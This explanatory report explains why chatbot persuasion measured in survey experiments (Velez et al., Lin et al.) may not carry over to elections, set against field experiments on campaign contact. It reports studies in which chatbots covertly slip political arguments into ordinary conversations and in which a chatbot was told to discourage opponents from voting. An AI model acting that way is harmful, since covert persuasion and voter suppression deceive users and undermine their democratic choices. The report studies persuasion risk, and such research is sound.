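# Why chatbot persuasion measured in experiments may not carry over to elections

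## How persuasion is measured, from a survey to a vote

Researchers who study political persuasion want to know whether a message changes what people think and, in the end, how they vote. In experiments with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, one conversation moves political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, including opinions of candidates for national office. Yet in 49 field experiments on campaign contact with voters, from door knocks to advertisements, the average effect on votes in American general elections was close to zero.

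Both findings can be right. The studies reach different people and measure different outcomes at different times, which may explain much of the gap.

### Survey experiments and field experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, usually for pay, and randomly assign some of them to see a message or hold a conversation. Everyone then answers the same questions. Studies of chatbots often give the comparison group a placebo chat on an unrelated topic, so that both groups talk to a machine and only the argument differs. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), the comparison group discussed impressions of autumn. Because the groups are assigned at random, a difference in their answers larger than sampling noise can be attributed to the conversation.

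That is a strong design for a narrow question. As Velez and his co-authors point out, it measures how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation takes place, but not how often such conversations would happen. It also relies on participants' answers, and a participant who guesses what the researchers hope to find may give that answer without changing their mind, which researchers call a demand effect.

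In a field experiment, researchers still assign the treatment at random, but they deliver it and measure its effect while people go about their ordinary lives. A campaign might take a list of 20,000 registered voters, send canvassers to the doors of 10,000 chosen at random and leave the rest alone. In the United States, researchers can look up whether someone voted, because that is public record, but not how they voted, because the ballot is secret. To measure vote choice, they have to survey the voters afterwards, preferably in a poll with no visible tie to the canvass, or randomise whole precincts and compare the counted votes. Both methods need very large samples to detect a small effect.

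Field experiments are realistic because voters can choose to stay home, and the canvasser has to compete with everything else that happens that week. But each experiment covers one campaign in one race, and Coppock notes in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* that critics sometimes fault even well-designed field studies for missing some feature of the decision at stake.

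### Scale points, percentage points and votes

A scale point is one step on a rating scale, often one that runs from 0 to 100. A percentage point is a change in the share of people who choose something. News reports easily confuse the two because both get shortened to "points", but they can differ widely.

Suppose 100 voters place themselves on a scale from 0 (certain to vote for Baker) to 100 (certain to vote for Adams), and those below 50 vote for Baker while those above 50 vote for Adams. A message then moves each voter four scale points towards Adams. The table shows the result in two electorates. It includes the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are, because researchers often divide a shift by the SD to compare studies that used different scales.

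| | Settled electorate | Unsettled electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Where the 100 voters start | 48 at 10, 2 at 48, 50 at 90 | 30 at 20, 20 at 48, 50 at 80 |
| Average shift | 4 scale points | 4 scale points |
| The same shift in SDs | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Votes for Adams, before and after | 50, then 52 | 50, then 70 |
| Change in Adams's share | 2 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

Only the voters who start at 48 switch to Adams. An average shift of four could also come from ten firm Baker voters who warm to Adams, moving from 0 to 40, but still vote for Baker, in which case Adams gains no votes.

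There is no fixed conversion from attitude change to votes, so researchers have to work it out for each study. Velez and colleagues treated a proposal for a universal basic income of $1,500 a month as a ballot measure, counting support as a yes and a neutral or opposed answer as a no. One conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its side (overt persuasion) moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations and the hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, report a nearly identical figure, 0.363, for a chatbot that argued in favour of immigrants. But their figure is in steps on a five-point scale, averaged over three policy questions, and in those units Velez and colleagues' effect would be 0.49. The 0.363-step change came with a rise of about 13 percentage points in support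 for one of the three policies, in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants.

Both conversions depend on where the cutoff for support is set. A person who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement is counted as a vote won, though no one in either study was casting a vote.

Field experiments need two more measures, because many people never receive the treatment they were randomly assigned. Suppose a campaign assigns 10,000 voters to a visit and the canvassers find 3,000 of them at home. Afterwards Adams's share is 0.6 percentage points higher among all 10,000 than in the comparison group. That 0.6 is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to the treatment, including the 7,000 it never reached. If being assigned a visit had no effect on those 7,000, the whole difference must come from the 3,000 who talked to a canvasser. Dividing 0.6 by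 0.3, the fraction of voters reached, gives 2 percentage points. This is the complier average causal effect, the estimated effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it.

The campaign's treasurer needs the intent-to-treat effect, 0.6, while someone judging the pitch needs the complier effect, 2. In a survey experiment the two figures are almost the same, because nearly everyone assigned to the conversation has it. Applying the survey figure to an electorate therefore means using what is in effect a complier effect as if it were an intent-to-treat effect.

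Low exposure to a chatbot's arguments does not always explain why their measured effect is small. Velez and colleagues tested stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot slips arguments into ordinary conversations without saying so. After eight weeks, the intent-to-treat effect was 0.034 SD, and 60% of the group had encountered the topic at least once. Dividing by 0.6 to adjust for exposure raises the effect only to about 0.06 SD, a sixth of the effect of a single overt conversation.

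### From the message to the ballot

For a message to change a vote, it must reach a person, who must then pay attention, accept the argument, still hold the new view on election day, and vote based on it. The core of this chain comes from the political scientist John Zaller, who in 1992 separated receiving a message from accepting it. This report uses the terms exposure (whether, and how often, a person receives a message) and acceptance (whether a person who has received it changes their view because of it). Chen and colleagues apply this distinction to chatbots and observe that existing research has concentrated on acceptance.

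The steps multiply. Take an invented state with a million voters and a campaign whose chatbot gets a conversation in front of 20% of them. Half of those read it with any care. Of the careful readers, 8% come round to the campaign's candidate, a result that would look impressive in a survey experiment. By election day 40% of the converts still hold the new view, and 60% of those turn out and vote on it:

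0.20 × 0.50 × 0.08 × 0.40 × 0.60 ≈ 0.0019

That is about 1,900 votes, or 0.19% of the electorate, even though the message persuaded eight of every hundred people who read it carefully. None of the steps is absurdly pessimistic. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the number of people it reaches would raise the total to about 3,800 votes. In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to take part and pay attention, and most ask their questions minutes after the conversation ends, so they skip most of the steps at which votes are lost.

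Multiplying these rates is valid only if each one describes the people left over from the step before. The 8% might come from paid participants who had no wish to discuss politics that day, while the people who would start such a conversation on their own may be committed partisans, whose views hardly change, or undecided voters looking for a reason to choose, whose views change a lot. Multiplying an acceptance rate from a survey by an exposure rate from another source therefore gives a rough guide to the order of magnitude, not a forecast.

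A campaign can also gain votes without changing anyone's mind, by getting supporters to the polls who would otherwise have stayed at home. Each additional Adams supporter who votes moves the margin by one vote, while a voter who switches from Baker to Adams moves it by two, since Baker loses a vote and Adams gains one. Public records show whether someone voted, but not for whom. The near-zero average from the 49 field experiments concerns which candidate people chose, so it does not show that campaigns fail to raise turnout.

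### An old disagreement

The gap between experiments and the outside world is much older than chatbots. Carl Hovland, a Yale psychologist who had tested the US Army's "Why We Fight" films on soldiers during the Second World War, asked in a 1959 paper why experiments and surveys gave such different pictures of attitude change. According to Irving Janis's encyclopedia entry *Hovland, Carl I.*, surveys gave the impression that mass communications affected very few people, whereas in experiments a single exposure to a persuasive message influenced between a third and a half of the audience.

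Hovland thought the results differed because experimenters and survey researchers studied different situations. Experimenters had captive audiences and tended to pick remote or unfamiliar issues, on which people had few strong views to defend. Survey researchers asked about issues people cared about. Their respondents had chosen what to read and hear, and had often discussed it with friends and family afterwards. Hovland recommended using the two methods together and did not conclude that either was wrong.

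Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared a survey experiment with a natural experiment on the same facts. In March 2007 they showed some participants in two national online surveys a short passage saying that the trust fund of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, would run out in 2018, and that of Social Security, the pension programme, not until 2040. In April the trustees of both programmes announced much the same thing, and 54 newspaper and television stories covered it. This was the natural experiment, because people received the information through a real event and no researcher decided who would see it.

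In one of the surveys, 61% of those who had read the passage knew that Medicare would run short first, compared with 47% of those who had not. After the news coverage, 45% of the group that had not read the passage knew this. A second study, on a new citizenship test in 2008, had similar results. In the survey experiment, the figures were 40% for those who had read about the test and 25% for the comparison group, which rose only to 26% once the real test was in the news.

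The researchers detected no learning in the public as a whole. They found an effect only among people likely to have seen the news, who learned the fact but mostly kept their opinions. Across three comparisons, the average gain in knowledge was 17 percentage points in the survey experiments and 11 among these exposed people, relative to the less exposed. For beliefs, such as whether Medicare was in crisis, the averages were 7 and 1.

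Low exposure explains much of this. Only about 30% of participants in the Medicare survey used a news source that carried the dates, and 27% in the citizenship study used one that mentioned the new test. If knowledge rose 13 points among the exposed 30%, as Barabas and Jerit estimated for the Medicare survey, the rise across the whole group would be about 4 points, far too small to detect among 163 people.

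Barabas and Jerit also suspect that competing messages weaken the effect of the news people do see, because the largest difference in learning (22 points against 9) remained after they narrowed the comparison to exposed people. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because that survey did not measure news exposure. They used a college degree as a substitute, and some of the "exposed" graduates presumably never saw the story. The missing belief effects also call for some caution, because each comparison had only a 38% to 54% chance of detecting a belief change as large as the one in the survey experiment. However, Barabas and Jerit put the chance of missing a real effect all three times at 17%.

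People had chosen for themselves whether to follow the news, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, avoided that problem by randomly assigning both who got the news and in which setting. They drew 12,000 registered voters around Tallahassee, Florida, none of them subscribers to the local newspaper, and assigned half to a laboratory experiment and half to a field experiment. In the field half, 3,000 households received a free Sunday subscription for a month, and everyone got a questionnaire by post about two weeks after the subscriptions began. The researchers offered the laboratory half $30 to come to a university campus, where the treatment group read four stories about state politics from the same Sunday papers and answered the same questions straight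 away. The laboratory experiment had 417 participants, and 1,135 people returned the postal survey.

The stories criticized the governor, Rick Scott. In the laboratory, 23% of those who had read the stories approved of him, versus 32% of the comparison group. In the field, the figures were 27% and 26%. Of 17 questions, six showed a statistically significant effect only in the laboratory and one only in the field. Laboratory effects were about 3 percentage points larger on average, and nearly all of that difference came from questions that closely matched the stories. On questions that none of the stories covered, such as approval of President Obama, neither setting produced an effect.

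Jerit and colleagues list three features of a laboratory that could inflate effects. Participants can hardly avoid the message, they know that someone is studying them, and they answer within minutes. To test roughly whether the delay mattered, the researchers looked only at people who had returned the postal survey within the first week. Three of the four significant differences between laboratory and field then disappeared. Part of the reason may be that a subsample of 448 makes any difference harder to detect, and that these people chose to reply early.

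The study's main figures are intent-to-treat effects. Estimating complier effects changed little because few households turned down the subscription. But the complier estimates count a household as treated if the newspaper was delivered, even if no one read it. Two of the four stories ran on page A6, and the researchers could not tell how many new subscribers read that far.

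## Forty-nine field experiments on campaign contact

Some campaigns have let researchers measure whether their efforts win votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, the political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2017) gathered 40 studies of whether mail, calls, visits and advertisements change which candidate Americans choose, and added nine of their own. They concluded that the best estimate of the effect in general elections, where Republicans face Democrats, is zero.

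### Forty older studies

Kalla and Broockman started with a list of studies from an earlier methods article, sent it to several mailing lists and asked the authors listed what was missing. Most of the studies they kept were randomised experiments. The rest were quasi-experiments, in which something other than the researcher, such as a cutoff in the campaign's rules, determined which of a group of similar voters the campaign contacted.

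They converted every result to percentage points of vote share. When a study had measured only a candidate's favourability, they used that instead. When a study had emphasised a subgroup chosen after the fact, they used the average for everyone. Wherever possible they used the effect on people the campaign actually reached (the complier effect), so a result near zero can't be explained by voters who were out when the canvasser knocked. For mail, though, being reached may mean only that a leaflet was delivered.

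The older studies supplied 29 estimates of the effect of contact in the last two months before election day. These averaged 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman translate this as about one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted, or one in 175 at the most optimistic. Experiments that randomised whole precincts and needed no survey averaged −0.02 points, so faulty survey answers do not explain the result. Kalla and Broockman also found at least five more experiments with null results that nobody had written up.

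Weighting each estimate by its precision reproduces the published average of 0.13, but about 70% of the weight falls on one mail experiment, from a 2004 paper by Alan Gerber, with an estimate of 0.01. Without that experiment, the average would be about 0.4, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.2. That is still small, but it leaves more room for a real effect. The evidence on personal contact was even weaker. Eight studies near election day averaged −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7.

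### Nine studies on the doorstep

Face-to-face conversation raises turnout more than mail or phone calls do, so it seemed the kind of contact most likely to persuade. Kalla and Broockman tested it in nine studies in 2015 and 2016, seven of them randomised. Working America, the community affiliate of the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, paid for and ran the canvassing.

Working America recruited voters by post to take online surveys with dozens of political, social and cultural questions, so that they would have little reason to connect the surveys with the later visit. Canvassers then visited these voters and used either a persuasive script or a placebo script. The two scripts were identical until the right person came to the door. The follow-up surveys went only to people in both groups who had answered the door.

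In the persuasive version, the canvasser asked voters which issue mattered most to them and whom they would vote for that day, described Working America as independent of any party, and then explained the candidates' records on that issue.

Four randomised experiments, in Ohio, North Carolina, Florida and Missouri, measured the effects of campaign contact in the last two months of the 2016 campaign. The pooled effect was −0.005 SD, with a standard error of 0.020. Kalla and Broockman treat 0.02 SD as roughly one percentage point, so the effect was about a quarter of a point opposite to what the campaign intended, give or take two points. When they combined all their late studies with the older ones on personal contact, the average effect was 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66).

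Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation for the zero effect, since the same operation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary and raised turnout by nearly two points in North Carolina in 2016. Voters were not tired of canvassers either, since the vast majority had received no other persuasive visit. And because the researchers randomised voters rather than whole campaigns, the other side could not have cancelled the effect by responding only to the voters who had been canvassed. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by autumn voters have already heard what they care to remember, and otherwise decide by party.

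"Zero" here means too small to matter much. At the top of the interval, 1.66 points per person reached, a campaign that talked to a fifth of the electorate would add about a third of a point to its vote share. That could decide a very close race, but few campaigns can hold that many conversations.

### Early contact works better, then fades

Eleven estimates come from experiments that contacted people more than two months before election day and surveyed them soon after the contact. These estimates average 2.13 points (−0.20 to 4.45). The average rises to 3.16 (1.34 to 4.99) without one study that found little effect from any of the seven channels it tested, which ranged from radio to Facebook.

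In four campaigns, researchers also went back to the voters later. The table gives Kalla and Broockman's estimates in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Campaign | Early contact, early survey | Early contact, late survey | Late contact, late survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Television, Rick Perry's race for governor of Texas | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
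| Canvass, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvass, Washington state legislature, 2015 | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not tested |

None of the four early effects was distinguishable from zero by the later survey. But for the mail and the Washington canvass, the late surveys were so imprecise that the early effect could have lasted in full. The television result is the firmest, because that effect had disappeared within a week.

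Early contact did not always work, either. Working America's first Ohio canvass, in May and June 2016, had almost no effect on the Senate race even in an immediate survey. The August canvass affected the Senate race but not the presidential race.

Most survey experiments resemble the first column and often take place when no election is near. Kalla and Broockman suggest that this timing explains some of the gap between the two kinds of study.

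A larger experiment, not among the 49, also fits the pattern. In *Persuasion and Persistence*, Nickerson (2025) reports that volunteers for Barack Obama's re-election campaign dialled about 345,000 numbers in 19 states in January and February 2012 and completed 16% of the calls. Two to five days after each attempt, a call centre unaware of the experiment surveyed the people on the list and a matched comparison group. Among respondents who named a candidate, a completed call raised Obama's share by 5.3 points (standard error 2.1).

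In an automated survey six to ten weeks later, the estimated effect was 5.0 points, and Nickerson concludes that about 80% of the original effect had lasted. But the survey had only 2,575 respondents and a standard error of 4.3, so the estimate is consistent with both full persistence and complete decay. By early June, 12 to 16 weeks after the calls and five months before the election, the effect was no longer detectable.

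Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that sizeable persuasive effects are very unlikely in real elections, partly because many experiments take place before voters' party loyalties are fully active. Nickerson does not think the Obama calls show that campaigns decide elections.

### Unusual candidates and carefully chosen voters

Apart from visits by the candidates themselves, Kalla and Broockman know of three studies in which contact near a general election had a statistically significant effect on voters. In each, the campaign had invested heavily in finding persuadable voters and faced an unusual opponent.

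In Oregon in 2008, a pro-choice group surveyed voters before a Senate election and mailed a leaflet only to those who supported abortion rights, many of whom wrongly believed that the Republican incumbent agreed with them. The leaflet corrected this belief and moved the vote by 3.9 points (1.2 to 6.6). Few campaigns can copy this, because most voters never answer the survey needed to decide who should get the leaflet.

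In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over HB 2, a state law that barred transgender people from bathrooms matching their gender identity. Black voters moved towards the Democrat and white voters moved away. Nobody had predicted this split, and after seeing it in the first experiment, Working America took many white voters off its lists.

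The third case is the 2016 presidential race in Ohio, where Working America used its experiment to identify the voters who seemed most open to persuasion, then concentrated on them. In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters about Candidates*, a short summary for a wider readership, Kalla and Broockman report that targeting guided by experiments produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition in one state's presidential race, and 9.3 more in another state's Senate race.

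Kalla and Broockman are more cautious, and say that all the exceptions could be statistical flukes. Their evidence on targeting comes from Ohio and North Carolina, where they compared how canvassed and uncanvassed voters changed over the same weeks. This difference-in-differences method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without canvassing, which is a stronger assumption than randomisation needs. It yielded four estimates for the presidential and Senate races, and only the one for Ohio's presidential race, 2.75 points (0.30 to 5.20), was clearly above zero. The four average about 0.9 points, with a standard error of about one.

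Candidates who knock on doors themselves may do better, but the confidence interval around the American general-election estimate of 20.7 points runs from 0.3 to 41. In Italy's 2014 municipal elections, Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons randomly assigned 26,000 voters to a visit from a council candidate, a visit from other canvassers or no visit. *Do Interactions with Candidates Increase Voter Support and Participation?* (2020) reports that candidates gained votes where they canvassed, but only at the expense of other candidates on their own list.

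### Primaries and ballot measures

Candidates in a primary all belong to the same party, and ballot measures have no candidates, so party labels don't help voters choose. Contact seems to persuade more in both kinds of election. The 23 estimates for ballot measures average 3.23 points (1.44 to 5.03). Twelve of them, ranging from −0.25 to 2.8 points, come from one experiment that mailed material to randomly chosen precincts.

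The seven estimates for primaries average 4.51 points, with an interval from −1.40 to 10.42. Kalla and Broockman call the effects in both kinds of election clear and significant, which is too strong for an interval that includes zero. Their Philadelphia experiment supports their claim better. Its 11-point effect was still about nine points in the last week of the campaign, although by then the estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero.

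In North Carolina, the canvassers left flyers for two races at the same doors. The flyers moved support by about nine points in the state Supreme Court race, which had no party labels, and by about three and a half in the governor's race. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that some people may have answered the survey with the flyer in front of them, but that would presumably have inflated both figures.

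If party labels are the reason persuasion is weak, a chatbot should have more influence when arguing about an unfamiliar referendum than when arguing for a presidential candidate. But even on ballot measures, the average effect in field experiments is about a seventh of the 21-point shift that Velez and colleagues recorded after one overt conversation about a hypothetical measure.

### Larger doses, and effects that cancel

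One complaint about field experiments is that they test too small a dose of campaigning. A pollster compared them to testing whether a single potato chip affects someone's health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested a much larger dose in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. In 2020 the left-leaning group Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states, and withheld the ads from a random group of voters. Targeted voters whom the platforms could match to an account saw the ads an average of 754 times.

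The experiment measured turnout from public voting records. Turnout was 54.6% in both the treatment group of 1.7 million and the comparison group of 288,000. The estimated effect was −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. This is an intent-to-treat effect, so it averages over the whole treatment group, though Facebook matched only 60% of that group. People shown an advertisement may also have taken in little of it, since about 1% of views of the promoted news stories led to a click and only about half of the videos played for at least two seconds.

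But turnout rose 0.4 points among people whom a statistical model rated as leaning to Biden and fell 0.3 points among those leaning to Trump. If the advertisements were encouraging Biden's supporters to vote and discouraging Trump's, a campaign that was working would produce an average effect on turnout near zero.

The evidence for this is modest. The 0.7-point gap is only just statistically significant, and the fall among Trump leaners is not significant by itself. Aggarwal and colleagues decided to split voters by these scores after seeing the early-voting data, where the gap was largest, but before seeing the final turnout. They could not measure vote choice, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone switched candidates.

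Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues did measure vote choice, by survey, in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. With Meta, they studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For randomly chosen groups of these users, Meta replaced every political advertisement with a non-political one for the last six weeks before the 2020 election. Facebook users in the comparison group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removing the political advertisements had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout, opinions of Trump or votes.

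Here too, effects could cancel, because both parties aimed their advertisements mostly at their own supporters. The advertisements could have pushed Democrats towards Biden and Republicans towards Trump, leaving Trump's average support unchanged. Allcott and colleagues therefore also counted votes for each user's own party. On that measure, exposure to Facebook's political advertisements brought a party about 2 net votes per 100 of its supporters, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. That interval includes zero, but it also includes effects large enough to be worth paying for in a campaign.

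The study's timing and its mix of advertisements would both tend to keep effects small. It covered the last six weeks of the campaign, by which time the early effects that Kalla and Broockman found had disappeared. Only 26% of the presidential advertisements tried to persuade, while 46% asked for donations.

Other digital studies were unlikely to detect an effect this size. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), in *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?*, randomised Facebook and Instagram advertisements by ZIP code in Florida in 2018. The advertisements appeared 1.1 million times, and their estimated effects were very small. Allcott and colleagues convert the result to −0.4 votes per 1,000 views, with a standard error of 8. Their own estimates are 0.4 to 0.9 votes per 1,000 views, which is too small for the Florida experiment to distinguish from zero.

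Larger syntheses since 2017 cover related questions. Christopher Mann and Katherine Haenschen's *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* pools 240 field experiments on turnout, where the effects of contact also shrink in prominent elections. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* covers 617 advertisements that campaigns tested in survey experiments on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. Nickerson cites an average effect of 0.85 points from that archive for advertisements about presidential candidates. This leaves a far smaller gap to explain between survey and field results than the effects of several points measured for chatbots.

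### What the zero leaves open

An experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 2.8 times the standard error, so detecting a one-point effect requires a standard error below 0.36 points. Of the 29 older estimates near election day, only the one from Gerber's mail experiment is that precise. The median estimate has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

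The wide margins of error also weaken the argument that contact fails everywhere. Kalla and Broockman tested for differences between the studies and found none beyond chance, but with margins that wide, a canvass with a five-point effect and one with no effect would often give similar results. They also found no groups, such as independents, that responded consistently, though they call some of these subgroup tests underpowered. Most of the experiments measured one extra contact, so many effects of a fraction of a point could still add up over a whole campaign.

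Outside the United States, *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?* (Pons, 2018) examines a door-to-door campaign for François Hollande in the 2012 French presidential election, in which volunteers knocked on five million doors. Pons randomly assigned precincts to canvassing and measured its effect using official vote counts. According to *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, canvassing raised Hollande's vote share in precincts assigned to canvassers by 3.24 points in the first round and 2.75 in the second, and part of the effect lasted until the 2014 European elections.

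Those figures come from the 791 territories, out of 3,260, where canvassers followed the random lists. Across all the territories Pons found no significant effect, perhaps because canvassers elsewhere chose for themselves where to go. Conditions in France may also have helped, since door-to-door canvassing was rare there and broadcasters had to give each candidate equal coverage, so a visit had less to compete with than in Ohio.

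None of the 49 studies tested anything like a long conversation with an AI that can answer each objection with more facts. Working America's canvassers had a script and a few points about each candidate's record, and Obama's volunteers read out the talking points they believed in most. If Kalla and Broockman are right that voters have already absorbed what they care to know, better answers will make little difference. But in their survey experiments during the 2020 presidential race, messages with more information persuaded more, and voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, according to the abstract in Democracy Chronicles' *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*. A chatbot that offers many facts might therefore persuade more voters than a canvasser in a state legislative race, where the candidates are less known, but no more in a presidential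 race.

The closest field evidence on sustained attention concerns human creators rather than chatbots. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Some of these participants could also take paid quizzes about the creators' non-political videos, and they watched 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

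Among these paid followers, policy views and opinions of the parties moved by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Those who followed mainly political creators were several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. This difference was largest in comparison with people paid to follow non-political creators, who had moved to the right. The shift in opinions of the parties was weaker by January, and turnout did not change. So persuasion is possible during a presidential campaign, at least among younger adults who spend months with the persuader. The researchers offered each quiz-taker up to $180 to secure that attention.

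## Chatbots arguing for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether a conversation with an AI can change which candidate people prefer. They ran survey experiments with members of online panels, covering the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

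### Eight minutes with a partisan chatbot

The American experiment ran from 22 August to 5 September 2024, at least two months before election day. Its 2,306 participants (1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents) came from Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, two platforms that pay people to take surveys. Before the chat, participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump), rated their own chance of voting on another 0–100 scale, and said whom they would vote for if the election were that day.

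The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump. They also randomly chose whether the conversation would be about policy or the candidates' personal qualities. Participants picked the issue or quality that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about it, which opened the chat.

The chatbot combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with a model from Perplexity that can search the web. Its instructions included the participant's rating, intended vote and chance of voting. It was told to make a polite, fact-based case for the assigned candidate, to encourage people who already favoured that candidate to vote, and to talk everyone else out of voting, for example by arguing that one vote makes no difference. The conversation lasted three rounds, or about eight minutes. Participants wrote about 32 words in the first round and slightly fewer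 in each later one.

Afterwards they answered the same questions again. The candidate experiments had no placebo conversation, so the main comparison is between people who talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates. That difference combines two effects in opposite directions, so it is roughly twice the effect of either chatbot alone. Lin and colleagues also report how far each group moved between the first answer and the second. Those figures separate the two effects, but they also include any change caused by asking people the same question twice.

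The Canadian and Polish experiments kept most of this design. In Canada, 1,530 people talked to a chatbot arguing for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, or the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, 2,118 people talked to one arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw, or Karol Nawrocki, the main candidate on the right. Everyone discussed policy, and the researchers dropped the instruction to discourage opponents from voting. They also randomly varied the underlying AI model and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between models.

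### Results by country

The table gives the differences between the two groups, with 95% confidence intervals. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the ordinary chatbot and exclude participants who talked to restricted versions.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate rating, in scale points | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Would vote for the left-leaning candidate, in percentage points | Harris, 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4) | Carney, 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | Trzaskowski, 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
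| Would vote for the right-leaning candidate, in percentage points | Trump, 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | Poilievre, 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) | Nawrocki, 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

The Polish votes are for the first round, which had other candidates. When Lin and colleagues asked about a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, the differences grew to 11.4 and 13.3 points.

People who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved most. The pro-Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Harris. Supporters had less room to move because most had put themselves at or near the end of the scale before the chat.

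For Canada and Poland, "ten points" can mean two things. It can be the gap on the rating scale between people who heard opposite cases, since each chatbot moved its listeners by about five points (4.6 towards Carney, 5.2 towards each of the other candidates). It can also refer to stated votes, which Lin and colleagues told their reviewers had shifted by roughly ten percentage points among people who initially supported the other candidate. Across all Canadian participants, stated votes rose by 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre, and the difference between supporters and opponents was not statistically significant.

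The American shifts are small in absolute numbers. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after the chat, a net gain of about 25 people out of 1,174. Among those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot, the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points, a net gain of about 16 people out of 1,132.

These figures are close to Kalla and Broockman's average of 2.13 points for early contact in general elections, even though participants in the chatbot experiments answered within minutes. The starting ratings had a standard deviation of about 43 points, so each chatbot's average shift of 1.4 scale points was about 0.03 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the effect of Velez and colleagues' overt conversation.

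Lin and colleagues suggest several reasons why the effect was smaller in the United States. Americans had already heard a lot about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. The race had only two main candidates. And a chatbot that praises Harris to a Trump supporter while also telling them not to bother voting may weaken its own message. The first reason resembles Kalla and Broockman's explanation for their own near-zero result, and it fits the data. The statistical model, which relies almost entirely on people's earlier ratings, accounts for 94% of the variation in Americans' ratings after the chat, but only 79% to 80% in Canada and Poland. However, the countries also differed in their instructions, topics and panels, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered.

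A fourth experiment found a similar pattern. In the week before the 2024 election, it tested chatbot persuasion on 501 Massachusetts residents, using a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, an issue with no party label and little advertising compared with a presidential race. Among the 193 without extreme views, those whose chatbot argued for the measure ended up 22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5) more supportive than those whose chatbot argued against it. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points further towards it than opponents who had argued with a chatbot about whether cats are better than dogs. The field experiments found the same order.

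### Who said they would vote

The American chatbots also raised their own side's stated chance of voting, by 2.6 points on the 0–100 scale among Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot and by 2.4 points among Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris one. Most of the gain came from people who had not already said they were certain to vote. The chatbots' attempts to discourage opponents from voting had no detectable effect. If anything, opponents' stated chance of voting rose very slightly.

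In Canada, the planned tests found no significant effect on voting likelihood. In Poland, Trzaskowski's supporters rated their chance of voting 4.4 points higher (1.0 to 7.8) after a chatbot argued for him than after one argued for Nawrocki, but Nawrocki's supporters showed no such effect.

Lin and colleagues also point to rises of more than five points among Canadian supporters who had started below the typical rating. These rises are weaker evidence, because people who give a low first answer tend to give a higher one the next time, whatever happens in between.

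### A month later

Between 4 October and 2 November, 84% of the American participants took another survey, on average 41 days after the chat. Lin and colleagues conclude that a little over a third of the original effect remained.

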